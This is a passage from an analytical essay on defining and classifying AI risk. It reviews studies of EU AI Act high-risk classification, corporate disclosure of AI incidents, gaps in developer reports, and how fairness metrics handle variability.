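A list of high-risk uses protects people only if companies can tell whether their products are on it. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) sorted 106 business systems under the proposed rules. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the other 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere between 18% and 58%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the final Act has different rules, including the exceptions in Article 6(3).

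In 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe published a classification of 628 German AI startups under the final text. A language model classified 2,451 uses using descriptions from company websites and product materials, and legal experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The smaller share of unclear cases is encouraging, but the two samples are too different to compare directly.

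The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute's figures do not establish its conclusion that this estimate does not apply to German startups. The Commission counted applications, whereas the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. If only 7% of uses were high-risk, a startup with four unrelated uses would have about a 25% chance (1 − 0.93⁴) of having at least one high-risk use. The study also left out the Article 6(3) exceptions, which could lower the high-risk share further.

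Some of the unclear cases depended on details that companies rarely advertise. For example, a program that plans shifts based on expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but could easily become high-risk if it used the workers' own characteristics.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how employees apply the rules themselves. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act, and 78 people at a large industrial company tried it. Researchers watched the first 11, and half of those who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool alone. The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about whether another EU law required an outside safety check.

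Several people in the observed group also misread the questions about banned practices. They considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which often led them to choose the wrong category. But Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, not accuracy, so an employee's confident mistake would look like a success in the survey.

Experts do not always agree either. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts all classified a hiring tool as high-risk but split over a segmentation tool. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell. Two of the five said the documentation alone did not support applying the rule on biometric categorisation, which had determined the tool's class. Five experts and two systems make a very small sample, but the difference in agreement is plausible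 because the Act lists recruitment by name, so nobody had to estimate the probability or severity of harm to classify the hiring tool.

Deciding whether a system complies with the Act takes more judgment. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts rated excerpts of technical documentation, with three experts rating each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper describes this as moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

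Language models also do best where the Act is most explicit. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios and was right about 82% of those it labelled high-risk. The paper found the border between limited and minimal risk much less clear, because the Act does not define those categories directly. The benchmark uses generated scenarios, which are probably more clear-cut than real products.

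These studies mostly test how people apply the Act's lists, and provide little evidence of how providers will use its definition of risk under Article 9.

### Which harms companies report

US securities law provides better evidence of how a definition affects what companies record. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, must disclose material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This test is close to the objectives-based definition, because harm to outsiders counts only if it might matter to the company's investors.

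Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

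Google's owner, Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk seen when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type seen when changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with human coders on samples. Matching by type also favors the companies somewhat, because a general sentence about AI errors can count as disclosing the risk of a specific incident. Even if disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of the incidents would still have none.

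Companies may assess social harms internally without telling investors, so the study does not show that they never assess them. It also has no comparison group that reports under a broader definition, so it cannot prove that the investor-based definition caused the gap, although one would expect such a gap from that definition. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which suggests that changing reporting requirements can change what companies do.

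Reports that developers publish with their models also have gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outside evaluators. It scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for outside studies of these subjects but included developers' reports even when the reports mentioned none of them.

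Developers' average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. But it rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, and some quarters included only a few models. Reuel and colleagues checked only whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether it was good.

Their ten interviews with developers' representatives suggest a reason for the gaps. One interviewee said that companies concentrate on toxic content because it is in "the corporate risk management model", while bias is less closely tied to reputation. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes match the problem that critics of the objectives-based definition expected.

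Reports can also miss familiar harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared recorded incidents with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. According to a summary by Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation.

### Equal averages, different risks

A report can also mislead when everyone agrees that a harm is in scope. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of disparate impact, the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group. If a hiring tool selects 17% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory.

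Suppose two hiring tools both average 0.85 over many job openings, and each tool's results follow a bell curve. The first tool's results have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.03 and fall below 0.8 in about 5% of openings. The second tool's results have a standard deviation of 0.05 and fall below 0.8 in about 16% of openings. The second tool is therefore about three times as likely to produce a discriminatory result, even though the averages are the same.

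A wider spread can make a tool fall below 0.8 less often. If both tools averaged 0.75, the steadier one would fall below 0.8 in about 95% of openings and the other in about 84%. An employer therefore needs to know both the average and the spread.

Wilson and colleagues reviewed 21 measures that researchers use to test the fairness of hiring tools, and concluded that 20 describe only the severity of unfairness. They also found that 21 of 28 sets of results included no estimate of variability, which is a fair criticism of the field. Their conclusion about severity depends on a strict test, under which a measure describes probability only if it follows the mathematical rules for probabilities. A difference between two selection rates fails this test, although it shows how much more likely members of one group are to be rejected than members of the other.

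Most of these measures do not include the probability that a particular job opening will have a discriminatory result. Gasiola and colleagues found a similar gap in the AI Act's use of "probability".

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. When the model GritLM chose its top 50 from white and Black men, the ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of cases. Only 21% of cases counted as harmful with a threshold of 0.666, which is based on the least uneven split of 50 candidates that is statistically significant.

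The rankings were the same under both thresholds. A provider that writes its own acceptability criteria could therefore cut its estimated probability of harm by more than half without improving its tool. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment simplifies real hiring, partly because no person reviewed the rankings. They also rate the knowledge behind their estimate as weak. They propose a one-page report card that lists severity, variability and gaps in knowledge separately, but they have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

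### One definition or several

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found that 13 influential documents all discussed risk management but defined it inconsistently. With a common definition of risk, such as the one Golpayegani and colleagues proposed, a company could keep one set of records and regulators could compare companies more easily.

The argument for having several definitions of risk is that different jobs need different ones. Touzet and colleagues observe that the meaning of risk "depends on context, use, operationalization and purpose". An exporter choosing a currency contract has to count possible gains, while a judge considering covert filming may not need a probability. Similarly, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes continuously managing an organisation's risks from assessing one system's risks, and notes that people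 often confuse the two.

A shared definition also doesn't guarantee consistent results. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes how France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK applied the same EU food safety rules but scored risks in very different ways. One explanation is that scientists had not agreed on a method for assessing those risks. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of large companies' statements about AI, human coders used the same definition to decide whether a passage acknowledged a risk. Agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

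A single definition of risk makes most sense within one legal regime, where a regulator has to compare similar products, so the Commission was right to insist that harmonised standards follow the AI Act. Across company boards, courts and engineering teams, several definitions seem better, provided that a company cannot use one to avoid a duty under another.

Allmendinger and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement for financial reporting. Under "double materiality", a company reports both the risks that matter to its investors and the risks it creates for other people. Companies already do this under the EU's sustainability reporting standards, but none of the standards' ten topics is specifically about AI.

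Adopting one definition of risk, or several, would not be enough to protect the teenagers who use the chatbot, because their deaths already count as harm under both Guide 51 and the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules don't require the company that sells the chatbot to assess the risk of those deaths, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. Legislators could add it without changing any definition of risk.
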